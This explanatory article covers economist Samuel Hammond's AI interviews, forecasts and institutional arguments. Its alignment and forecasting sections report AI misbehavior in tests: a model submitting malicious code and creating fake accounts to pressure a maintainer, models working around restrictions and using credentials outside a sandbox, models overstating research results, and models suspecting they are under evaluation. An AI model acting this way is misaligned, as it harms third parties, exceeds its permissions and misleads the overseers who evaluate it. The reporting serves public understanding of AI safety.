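# Samuel Hammond's podcast appearances and interviews on AI

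## Who is Samuel Hammond, and where has he been interviewed about AI?

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist in Washington, D.C., who writes and speaks about how artificial intelligence will affect governments, companies and other institutions. He is chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, and also directs its AI policy work, which FAI renamed Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026. Since 2023 he has discussed his views in long interviews, some over two hours, with hosts whose opinions of AI differ widely.

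His biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Saint Mary's University and a master's in the same subject from George Mason University and Carleton University. He was a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason, and an economist specializing in regional development for the Government of Canada. He then directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he is still a senior fellow. He was a senior economist at FAI in 2023, its chief economist by April 2025, and also its head of AI policy by mid-2026.

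None of those posts was technical, and Hammond argues like an economist. In a 2023 interview, whose transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, the host Gus Docker asked him whether more computing power could make up for weak data or algorithms. Hammond answered partly by pointing to incentives, citing the economist Julian Simon, who bet against Paul Ehrlich's warnings about population growth. Simon did not have to foresee fracking, Hammond said, because he understood that high oil prices would send people looking for more oil. Hammond applies the same reasoning to AI. So much money and talent is going into the search for better designs that he can be confident someone will find one, without knowing which it will be. The analogy holds only if a workable design is within reach, which Hammond assumes when he calls the range of possible designs "a relatively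 finite search space."

The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning nonprofit that tries to bring technologists and policymakers closer together. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and now works mainly from Washington. It took its present name in April 2023, according to its *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond says its AI program began the same month.

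The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no positions as an institution, so Hammond speaks for himself in interviews. FAI's *About Us* also lists technology companies among its supporters, including Uber, Waymo and the AI developer Reflection AI, and this is relevant context for his comments on regulation.

### From libertarian to "techno-realist"

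Hammond gave a full account of his politics in 2025 on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that works to reduce the harms of technology. In CHT's transcript, *The Narrow Path*, co-host Daniel Barcay introduced him as a self-described former accelerationist, meaning someone who once wanted technology to advance as fast as it could, but Hammond preferred the term "techno-realist."

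Hammond said he was once "very much a hardcore libertarian," but history changed his mind. He came to see property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom as recent inventions that weak states had not necessarily produced. In some cases, he concluded, they appeared as states grew stronger, when new technology helped rulers consolidate armies, collect taxes and build bureaucracies. Drawing on an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, he also came to believe that free markets set off the Industrial Revolution, but that the new industries caused harms that led governments to create health and safety regulators and, later, welfare states. Hammond calls this a "package deal."

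Hammond still doesn't want to slow technology down. Barcay described his approach as innovation-first, and Hammond's leading recommendation to CHT was that the United States and its allies keep their advantage in AI. But he changed his mind about how much to expect from government and how fragile it is. He reasons that if the last great burst of invention remade the state, the next one should by default do the same, probably faster. Much of the discussion in his AI interviews is therefore about courts, tax collection and police powers.

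### The interviews

The journalist Robert Wright was one of the first to interview Hammond about AI. Their conversation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), has the same theme as an article Hammond had just published in Politico. That autumn, Hammond gave a much longer interview to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The interview, *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, ranges from information theory to robotics. He returned to FLI for *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* (2024).

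Other hosts interviewed him from the opposite perspective. TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning technology policy group, invited him onto its *Tech Policy Podcast*. In Upstream's *Sam Hammond on AI, e/acc, and Institutional Disruption*, the investor Erik Torenberg interviewed him about topics including "effective accelerationism," a movement for the fastest possible technological progress. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, had him on its show *Generative Now*.

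Hammond's interviews in 2024 and 2025 often dealt with American politics. Before the 2024 election, Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, interviewed him for another show, *Moment of Zen*, and later reposted the interview as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*. Labenz wanted to give a fair hearing to two people who supported Donald Trump partly because of AI. On Inauguration Day in 2025, Hammond appeared on *AI Summer*, and the episode's description, Metacast's *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025), introduces him as a Trump supporter. He still criticized the administration. By April, according to TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), he was telling the technology show TBPN that the administration's "tariff chaos" was distracting the Commerce Department from stopping chip shipments to China.

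Hammond also appears on his employer's programs. He discussed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting commission, on *The Dynamist*, and returned in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In February 2026 he was a guest on the first episode of *The Frontier*. The same month he spoke to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

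| Date | Program and host | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | *Nonzero*, Wright | 61 min | A Manhattan Project for AI safety; what he thinks AI "doomers" get wrong |
| October 2023 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | Over 2 h | Human-level AI, transaction costs, state power, open-source AI |
| Undated | *Tech Policy Podcast* #369, TechFreedom | – | The "AI and Leviathan" essays |
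| 22 August 2024 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | Over 2 h | AI agents, technical change and regime change, nationalization |
| Autumn 2024 | *Moment of Zen*, Nathan Labenz | – | AI and the case for Trump |
| 20 January 2025 | *AI Summer*, Dean Ball and Timothy B. Lee | 58 min | Preparing the government for AI; export controls |
| 8 April 2025 | TBPN | – | Tariffs, chips, energy and China |
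| 2025 | *Your Undivided Attention*, Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay | 48 min | Surveillance, institutions and the "narrow path" |
| 2025 | *The Dynamist* (FAI) | – | Joint interview with Dan Hendrycks |
| July 2025 | *Generative Now* (Lightspeed) | – | AI policy, for an audience of investors and founders |
| February 2026 | *ForeCast*, Forethought | – | Private alternatives to government; Estonia and the UAE as models |
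| 27 February 2026 | *The Frontier* (FAI), Tim Hwang | – | Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War |

After February 2026, Hammond seems to have given fewer long interviews and more talks and panel appearances. Drayson mentions in *Updates from the AI Team* a Washington debate on whether to slow AI or speed it up, and a conversation Hammond hosted at the Manifest conference about the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. Hammond also spoke at an event for congressional staff on AI in warfare, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

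Large news organizations mostly quote Hammond, while podcasts give him long interviews. In the spring of 2026, The Atlantic quoted him on government intervention in the AI industry, and The New York Times cited him on whether AI models might be conscious. When the Anthropic dispute made AI policy front-page news, the big interviews went to his colleague Dean Ball, who appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show* and CNN's *5 Things*, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026). Hammond has probably come closest to a mass political audience on Steve Bannon's *WarRoom*, where he discussed AI and competition with China in late 2025, according to the foundation's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025).

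### What the interviews add to the essays

Most of these conversations start from something Hammond has written on his blog, *Second Best*. TechFreedom built its episode on "AI and Leviathan," a three-part essay which argues that AI will strengthen private people and firms faster than governments can adapt. The first FLI interview has a segment with the same title. The second FLI interview refers repeatedly to "Ninety-five Theses on AI," his 2024 list of short numbered claims. The list leaves out the defense of each claim, so an interviewer can pick one and ask Hammond to defend it.

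In 2023, Docker asked Hammond about a sentence he had written, which said AI was advancing by imitating the source of human data, "which is simply the brain." Docker wanted to know whether that approach would hold all the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can). Hammond said it would hold this decade for systems that can learn any human task from examples. But he was less sure than his written sentence suggests. He accepted that there were "genuine potential architectural gaps," because models stop learning when developers finish training them, whereas people go on learning. He treated whether to call the result AGI as a question of words.

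Barcay objected that if the effects of technology come as a package deal, people may conclude that they have no choice to make. Hammond compared them to a surfer, who needs skill but can do nothing until a wave comes. He added a story from FAI's tenth-anniversary gala, where the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, that superintelligence might bring growth of 10 percent a year and also lead humanity down a "post-human" path. Roberts was delighted by the growth but rejected the post-human path. Hammond's point was that it may be impossible to have one without the other. That did not answer Barcay, who wanted to know which parts of the package people can still refuse. Hammond came closer a few minutes later, when he said that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable and that the open question is what limits to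 put on it.

Some of Hammond's best-known examples come more from his talks than from his essays. In one, he asks the audience to imagine waking up to find that everyone has X-ray glasses. People could get used to a world without privacy, line their walls and clothes to block the rays, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep them for itself. Hammond expects a mixture of all three. He rules out only the outcome in which nothing changes, which he thinks many people assume will happen with AI.

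On the first episode of *The Frontier*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published with a transcript, Hammond defended the AI company Anthropic against the Department of War, which wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude in ways the company would not accept. He based his defense partly on "emergent misalignment," the finding that a model trained on a little bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. He feared that pushing Claude toward killing might damage the rest of its character. His colleague Tim Hwang, the host and FAI's general counsel, asked whether that was an argument for keeping AI out of war altogether. "Potentially," Hammond said. He then pointed out that narrower systems already guide weapons, and suggested that Anthropic could build the military a separate version of Claude. That would be practical, but it would give the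 military the kind of model he had just warned about.

Podcast interviews can also include claims that an editor might question. On *ForeCast*, Hammond presented the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in an age of plenty. When the host raised the treatment of guest workers, Hammond answered that conditions there are better than in some neighboring states. A listener commented under the episode that the UAE is probably backing the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, and cited estimates that the group had killed about 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher. The listener found the UAE "profoundly bleaker" as a model for the future than the conversation had made it sound.

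The transcripts contain some errors. CHT's has "entropic models" where Raskin must have meant Anthropic's, and *The Cognitive Revolution* prints Labenz's introduction to the 2023 interview under Docker's name.

### How far the interviews have carried his views

That introduction is some of the best evidence of Hammond's reach. At the end of 2023, Labenz reposted a few episodes from other podcasts that he had been "jealous of" when he first heard them, beginning with Hammond's. Labenz's show then ranked twentieth among technology podcasts on Spotify and thirty-first on Apple, though those rankings are for the whole show, and the number of people who played this episode is unknown. Labenz followed up a year later with the election interview, which he introduced by calling Hammond a thinker he generally respects and mentioning the earlier episode.

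Raskin also said on air that he had heard Hammond speak at a small conference in Berkeley in 2024, and that CHT had borrowed a little of that talk for co-founder Tristan Harris's TED talk about a "narrow path" for AI. Raskin thought Hammond had borrowed from CHT too, since his talk seemed to use material on surveillance from CHT's presentation *The AI Dilemma*. Hammond's ideas did reach a much larger audience this way, but through the conference talk and not the interview, which came later. In the interview, Hammond traced the phrase "narrow path" to an earlier book, *The Narrow Corridor*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

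Both examples come from people who already work on AI. It is hard to say whether the interviews have persuaded anyone else, because nobody has published audience figures for the individual episodes.

There is also no sign that an interview changed a policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025) repeats Hammond's own judgment that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected several of the FAI team's recommendations, including tighter export controls on advanced chips. It doesn't credit any podcast, and the plan's drafters may have heard the same advice from many other people. Hammond also has more direct ways to reach officials. In the same quarter, he testified to a House subcommittee about the need to monitor frontier AI and secure computing resources, and FAI trained a group of conservative policy staff, two of whom went on to AI jobs at the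 White House.

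## How close does he say human-level AI is, and has he been right?

In September 2023 Hammond wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* that AI able to imitate people on most tasks was "plausible this decade and probable within 15 years." He defended his reasoning to Docker a few weeks later. He preferred the term "human-level" AI because people mean different things by "AGI." He said the AI researcher Yann LeCun could put AGI decades away because LeCun meant a machine that learns as a child does, from very few examples. Hammond cares only about output, so it is enough for him if experts can't tell a system's scientific manuscript from a colleague's.

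### Setting a date by imitation

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Hammond argues that because human brains produced that text, a model that predicts it well enough must reproduce much of what goes on in a brain. He then asks how much compute it would take before nobody could tell the model from a person, and when developers will have that much.

The measure of how good the copy is, "cross-entropy," is a model's average surprise, in bits, at each word of human text. If the model gave a word probability p, its surprise at that word is log₂(1/p). Hammond's essay instead defines cross-entropy as the number of bits it takes to tell two streams of data apart. That can't be right, because training lowers cross-entropy while making the streams harder to tell apart.

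Suppose people end a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. A perfect model gives each word a probability of one half, and its average surprise is 1 bit. No model can do better, because people are that unpredictable. A cruder model gives "tea" 75 percent and "coffee" 25 percent. Its surprise is 0.42 bits at "tea" and 2 bits at "coffee," which averages 1.21. The extra 0.21 bits per word is evidence that an ideal judge can use to tell the model from a person. Odds of 99 to 1 require about 6.6 bits of evidence, so the judge would need about 30 such words. If the model improves to 55 and 45 percent, the excess shrinks to 0.007 bits and the judge needs about 900 words.

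Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned this into a forecasting method, the "direct approach." Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. To estimate the compute, they use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models:

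L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the unpredictability that no model can remove, like the 1 bit in the tea example. The other two terms shrink slowly as models and data grow. Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu's research group, uses exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. With those exponents, forcing the judge to read ten times as much text takes about three million times as much compute.

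A lot therefore depends on how long the imitation has to remain convincing. Epoch chose the length of a scientific manuscript, but its 80 percent range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That range alone corresponds to about thirteen orders of magnitude of compute. Human judges are also slower than ideal ones, and Epoch's median guess of 53 times slower came from a poll of its own staff.

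In his essay, Hammond gives the central estimate as around 10³² arithmetic operations, ten million times the largest training run of 2023. He also writes that the compute behind milestone models was growing 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms doubled its effect every nine months. Together, those trends give roughly tenfold growth a year, which would close the gap in about seven years, around 2030. Epoch's model also caps spending and algorithmic progress, which pushes some of the probability much later. Hammond told Docker that the model's single most likely year was 2029 and its median about 2036, and that its creators personally leaned toward 2029 or 2030.

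He called this an upper bound, because developers would find something better than brute-force imitation. A tennis player, for example, starts by copying good players and later learns from which shots win. But the method sets only a soft upper limit on the compute needed, not on the date, which also depends on continued investment. Epoch had already lowered its compute estimate in July 2023 to allow for shortcuts, so anyone who subtracts a few years from the model's date for the same reason may be counting the shortcuts twice.

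After Epoch revised its assumptions about spending and algorithms in October 2023, its published median became 2029, seven years earlier than the one Hammond quoted. Epoch warns that the output doesn't represent its researchers' overall view. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, the post that introduced the method, says the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though existing models were probably worse.

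*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model on forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. The model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 percent with the experts'. When the organizers asked the two groups directly, the superforecasters said 3.75 percent and the experts 16 percent, so people can accept the model's inputs and still strongly disagree with its answer. Hammond sides with the model's extrapolation. He likes to cite the International Energy Agency, which kept predicting that solar construction would level off while it actually rose almost vertically.

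### Brains, evolution and interest rates

Hammond has two further reasons to think the problem is solvable with roughly current methods. One is "universality," the finding that separately trained neural networks often represent data in similar ways. He told Docker, speaking "as a layperson," that networks trained on images also resemble the brain's visual cortex. He thinks this is because brains and training runs both favor compact representations, brains because energy is scarce and networks because training tends to find simple solutions. This is decent evidence about vision but weaker evidence about planning or judgment, which nobody has mapped nearly as well in the brain.

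The other reason comes from the history of life. Intelligence on Earth required a series of improbable "hard steps," such as the first self-copying molecule and the first multicellular organism. Yet life appeared here almost as early as the universe allowed, so Hammond infers that hard steps are easier than they look. Each step takes a long time to find, but once found, it reinforces itself. He thinks AGI is another such step, and that the search for it has already succeeded. The argument is weak because anyone able to make it must live on a planet where every step succeeded.

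Docker's best challenge was that real interest rates should be high if investors expected AGI soon. People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, and companies would be borrowing heavily to build data centers. Rates in 2023 didn't seem to reflect such an expectation.

Hammond answered that rates had risen quite a bit, perhaps partly because of AI, though he admitted there were many other causes. He also doubted that market prices reflect events very far ahead. A mispricing disappears only if someone can profit from correcting it, and the largest pools of money belong to pension funds and insurers that avoid unusual bets. His example was the image library Shutterstock, whose market value had held steady while AI image generators spread. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had borrowed enough to double his investments in stocks exposed to AI.

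These answers are in tension. If rising rates are a sign that investors see AI coming, then investors have some foresight, and the lack of a larger rise should count against him. He also said that the efficient market hypothesis must be false or Silicon Valley wouldn't exist, but founders can get rich by building something new even if public markets correctly price everything already known. He still has a more modest point, that low rates are weak evidence against AGI when few large investors would bet on it anyway.

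### What he means by superintelligence

Hammond's forecasts for superintelligence are harder to compare, because the word changes its meaning.

| Occasion | What he means | When |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Docker, 2023 | Models "bigger than all the brains combined," with a strong awareness of their own situation | Maybe the 2040s; not this decade |
| *Your Undivided Attention*, 2025 | One unified agent far above human intellect in every way | No date; perhaps never |
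| FAI statement, November 2026 | Persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts in several respects | Already here |

By 2024 he was calling superintelligence an "ideological goal," a phrase that has its own segment in the second interview listed by the Future of Life Institute. In the conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he explained that companies want agents that can do office work, but there is little market demand for a single system that surpasses people at everything. He said China was trying to automate factories. In his view, a handful of chief executives would decide whether anyone builds a "sky god," and they are few enough that they could in theory coordinate, as countries have over nuclear weapons.

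That is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he told Docker that competition made a pause in AI development "virtually impossible." The two positions are consistent only if the agents that customers want are clearly distinct from the superintelligence that they don't want, which is doubtful. An agent that can do any office job can presumably do AI research, and a company that sells such agents has a strong commercial reason to use them to build better ones.

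In the November 2026 statement that renamed FAI's program, Hammond raises the possibility that AI could automate its own research. He writes that today's frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition." They work in large teams for weeks and find software flaws that people had missed for decades.

Most of the apparent shift from the 2040s to "already" comes from the looser definition. A system that beats experts in several respects would not have met his 2023 standard, and certainly not his 2025 one. The statement itself describes superiority in "literally every cognitive domain" as still to come. It says this "may soon" happen, which does sound faster than the 2040s, but "soon" has no date, so it's impossible to say how much faster. The new label has some use for lawmakers who would otherwise write one rule for both spam filters and autonomous agents, but it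 shouldn't count as a forecast that came true.

### The forecasts in late 2026

He made his most successful prediction on *AI Summer* in January 2025. According to Metacast, he expected very rapid progress wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and slower progress on open-ended problems. Mathematics did advance quickly. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported that month. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

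Open-ended work has indeed gone more slowly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

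That result fits Hammond's broad distinction but complicates it. A training method is fairly easy to check because you can run it and measure the gain. But the models lacked good ideas to check, and each attempt cost money. So a reliable test may not be enough for rapid progress when every trial is slow or expensive. The result also suggests that in October 2026 the self-improving AI in FAI's statement was still in the future.

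In a 2023 essay, Hammond forecast human-level AI by 2038 at the latest, so his deadline has not passed. His benchmark, a manuscript that experts can't distinguish from a human's, still looks hard to meet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Hammond also predicted in 2023 that AI would replace human reviewers of scientific papers within five years. Baig, Joren and Benton reported in *TASTE* (August 2026) that the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time on which of two safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

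He seems to have been right about the pace of progress but only partly right about how it would happen. In 2023 he called compute "the main unlock," and FAI's 2026 statement says that the underlying architecture hasn't greatly changed. But nobody could have trained a model to imitate a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no human had written one. Progress in mathematics has depended heavily on rewarding models for correct answers. He had allowed for this, but it is closer to the tennis player's second stage than to the human emulator at the center of his argument.

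### How quickly will people adopt it?

In the 2023 interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, Hammond made the bolder prediction that adoption of human-level AI would face "very low" frictions. He argued that older automation forced companies to redesign their work around a machine, while a human-level system could watch an employee for an hour or two and then take over without anything else changing. He joked that AGI would probably arrive before the last fax machine disappeared.

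Docker thought AI would take over jobs more gradually, doing perhaps 20 percent of tasks and then 40. Hammond agreed that the pace would depend on how reliably each task must be done. Programmers already welcomed tools that might write half their code and leave them to debug it, while regulators wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers. By 2025 he had gone further, telling Raskin and Barcay that existing laws in health care, finance and education would slow the spread of AI and that he would like to get rid of many of them.

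Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly it has effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Hammond now suggests that the main obstacle is law, in which case repealing the right rules should lead to rapid adoption. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a hospital freed from those rules would still take years to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes and which staff to retrain.

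Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* offers the best reply on Hammond's behalf, which is that a capable enough AI could manage its own rollout, doing the IT department's work and even planning the staff training. It also treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect delay. More than a billion people already use AI, so individuals adopt it fast. But Hammond's original claim was about giving AI a colleague's job, which is a much bigger step than asking a chatbot for help. He has always made an exception for government, where he expects adoption to lag.

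### Is alignment easier than people feared?

Hammond gave Docker three reasons for optimism about alignment. Language models understand human values in context, so the old fear that a machine would follow an instruction too literally, with disastrous results, no longer makes much sense to him. Universality suggests that the models' inner workings won't be wholly alien. Researchers were also making progress at interpreting them.

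Docker objected that a model can say the right words without having learned the right values, and might behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Hammond agreed, and compared training with human feedback to the evolution of dogs, which look guilty because looking guilty earns them treats. He also limited his optimism to roughly human-level systems. He said some of it "goes out the window" for vastly larger models with strong situational awareness, which he didn't expect this decade.

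Raskin pressed him again in 2025, arguing that more powerful models were harder to control. Hammond replied that the best models had become "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years before. Raskin pointed out that OpenAI's o3 deceived people more than earlier models had. Hammond said such problems weren't insurmountable and that basic access controls would help a lot, then turned to people who misuse obedient AI, such as a man who tells a bot to harass his ex-girlfriend. Such misuse is a serious danger, but Hammond didn't answer Raskin's point by raising it. He did acknowledge that the move toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, would bring "a whole host of other problems."

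Evidence from 2026 strengthens Docker's objection. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person did not make it attack less. Yet when they asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

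Access controls also have a mixed record. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The company considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Later results fit the trend Hammond described to Raskin. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2, a newer model, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5. But in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). If a model suspects it is being tested,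 its better behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. That suspicion also looks like an early form of the situational awareness that Hammond had predicted would not arrive this decade.

In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

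## Why does he expect AI to overwhelm government institutions?

Hammond's argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why companies exist if markets work so well. A company could hire a contractor for every task, but it would have to find each one, haggle over the price and check the work. Economists call these transaction costs. Where they are high, it is cheaper to employ people and manage them directly.

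Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A private road builder might have to bargain with 500 landowners, as Docker put it in the 2023 interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, while a government can take the land. The second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) applies this to pollution. Factories and their neighbors could in principle negotiate over every ton of smoke, but a tax is cheaper to run.

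AI makes it cheaper to find information, make deals and monitor behavior. Hammond's example was the game company Activision, which planned to moderate voice chat with language models. Older filters looked for banned words, so players switched to euphemisms, which a language model can recognize. If these costs determine what governments, companies and markets each do, AI should change how work is divided among them.

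Costs alone don't determine who gains, though. Hammond's essay cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. The bureaucracy grew because railroads and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. To conclude that AI will weaken liberal governments, Hammond must also claim that companies will adopt AI much faster than government agencies, and that constitutional rights will stop governments from using it in ways that companies can.

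Hammond has good reasons to expect government to adopt AI slowly. The United States has no national ID, and he told Docker that its tax agency relies on software from the Kennedy era. He also blames what the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls the "procedural fetish," citing New York's congestion pricing plan, which spent more than three years in environmental review and lawsuits. Docker suggested that written procedures should help, since software can follow them step by step. Hammond replied that procedures preserve whatever worked in the past, and that often "there's no process for changing the process." His colleague Dean Ball told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that agencies are adopting AI, but slowly, partly because of data-privacy and freedom-of-information laws.

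The claim about constitutional limits is weaker. Ball pointed out to the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a government with a few thousand intelligence analysts doesn't have enough people to study most citizens' lives. With millions of AI agents it could, and no law would have to change. If so, scarce labor was protecting privacy as much as the Constitution was, and AI could make the state stronger.

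### X-ray glasses and the narrow corridor

In his talks, Hammond uses the example of X-ray glasses, which would give everyone a new power over everyone else. Hobbes thought people escape this kind of conflict by handing some of their freedom to a ruler who keeps the peace. The government could follow his advice by confiscating the glasses, but then it alone could see through walls. Technical defenses such as lead-lined clothes would avoid that but burden everyone. People could also change their norms, which would take no resources to enforce but would require them to give up privacy. Waiting for others to act is risky because each person would most like to own the only pair.

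Hammond told Docker that AI can already recognize people by their walk, reconstruct a password from the sound of typing on a Zoom call, and detect people behind walls from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Some of this works on old recordings, from which better models can extract more. He would therefore delay the public release of such tools to give defenses time to catch up, though he doubts that anyone can withhold them permanently.

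He also said that systems could detect deception from video alone with over 95 percent accuracy. He named no study, and the figure is misleading. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported 96 percent accuracy in *A Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2018), but their system also used the sound and the transcript. They used only 121 courtroom clips, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would work on other people in other settings. Even 95 percent accuracy would be poor for mass screening. If 1 statement in 100 is a lie and the detector is equally accurate on lies and truths, then in 10,000 statements it would catch 95 lies and wrongly flag 495 true statements.

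Hammond frames this with Acemoglu and Robinson's "narrow corridor," in which liberty survives only while the state and society balance each other. His essay contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Swiss cantons share a dependable legal order, while Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban. AI strengthens both the state and society, because it helps security agencies sift data and gives private individuals some of the abilities of a spy agency. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) calls the dangers on either side of the corridor a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan."

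Despotism may also come from private surveillance. People buy doorbell cameras and voice assistants for themselves, and Hammond thinks the result could be even more oppressive than government surveillance, because there would be nobody to appeal to.

### From taxis to courts

His favorite example of an institution losing its function is the taxi commission. Passengers on the street couldn't judge a driver, so cities licensed and tested drivers for them. Uber and Lyft found the passenger a car, set the price in advance and used ratings to monitor drivers. According to the third part of the essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years. Hammond calls this a regime change in miniature. He thinks it was a huge improvement for most people, though he acknowledges how badly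 it hurt taxi drivers, some of whom killed themselves.

But New York's commission still exists, and it licenses Uber's drivers too. The platforms took over matching and much of the quality control, but in 2018 the city reasserted its authority by freezing most new ride-hail licenses and approving minimum pay for drivers. This outcome is closer to the shared control Hammond hopes for than to the displacement he predicts.

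Courts are his example of an institution that could fail even if nobody misuses AI. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he asked Raskin and Barcay to imagine that everyone has an AI lawyer. People would then file claims that were never worth a lawyer's fee. A court that can decide 1,000 cases a year can handle 950 filings, but if filings rise 30 percent, to 1,235, its backlog grows by 235 cases a year. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks out a website by flooding it with requests. Each person acts sensibly, like fans at a hockey game who stand up to see better until everyone is standing and nobody has a better view.

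Hammond expects courts to adopt some form of AI judge or lose much of their work to private arbitration. He gave no figures on filings, and his own theory suggests a reason for doubt. If AI makes bargaining easier, it also makes settling easier, and two sides whose models predict the same verdict have little reason to go to trial. Private arbitrators also need courts to make the loser pay.

### The techno-feudal timeline

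Hammond's 2023 essay extends the taxi example to most of government. It describes what he thinks will happen by default, if American institutions barely adapt. He discussed it with Docker a few weeks later and said he used "techno-feudalist" as a description rather than an insult, since some people would prefer such a world.

| Period | What Hammond expected |
|---|---|
| 2024–27 | Most online content is synthetic; media companies fight AI; intelligent malware spreads; websites shut out bots; science speeds up |
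| 2028–31 | AI can do most human tasks; office job losses mount; Congress panics and passes reforms that are too timid |
| 2032–35 | AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts; tax revenue falls; people rely on private arbitration and private safety ratings |
| 2036–39 | General-purpose robots arrive; families leave public schools; neighborhoods run their own surveillance networks |
| 2040s | Cities become company towns; one of them trains an AI on a machine with billions of times the computing power of all human brains |

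Two of the predictions for 2024–27 have clearly come true. Science has sped up, at least in mathematics, and media companies have sued AI developers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. The lawsuits were fairly easy to predict, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when the essay came out. Websites had also started closing off their data by then, as Hammond told Docker.

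The malware prediction has at most partly come true. He imagined an outbreak like the Morris worm, which crippled the early internet in 1988. Claude Mythos 5 did attack a real software project in the July 2026 test, but it didn't spread from computer to computer. It is hard to tell whether most online content is synthetic, because AI writing gets harder to identify as models improve. His central prediction is that courts and tax collection will fail, which he doesn't expect until 2032 at the earliest.

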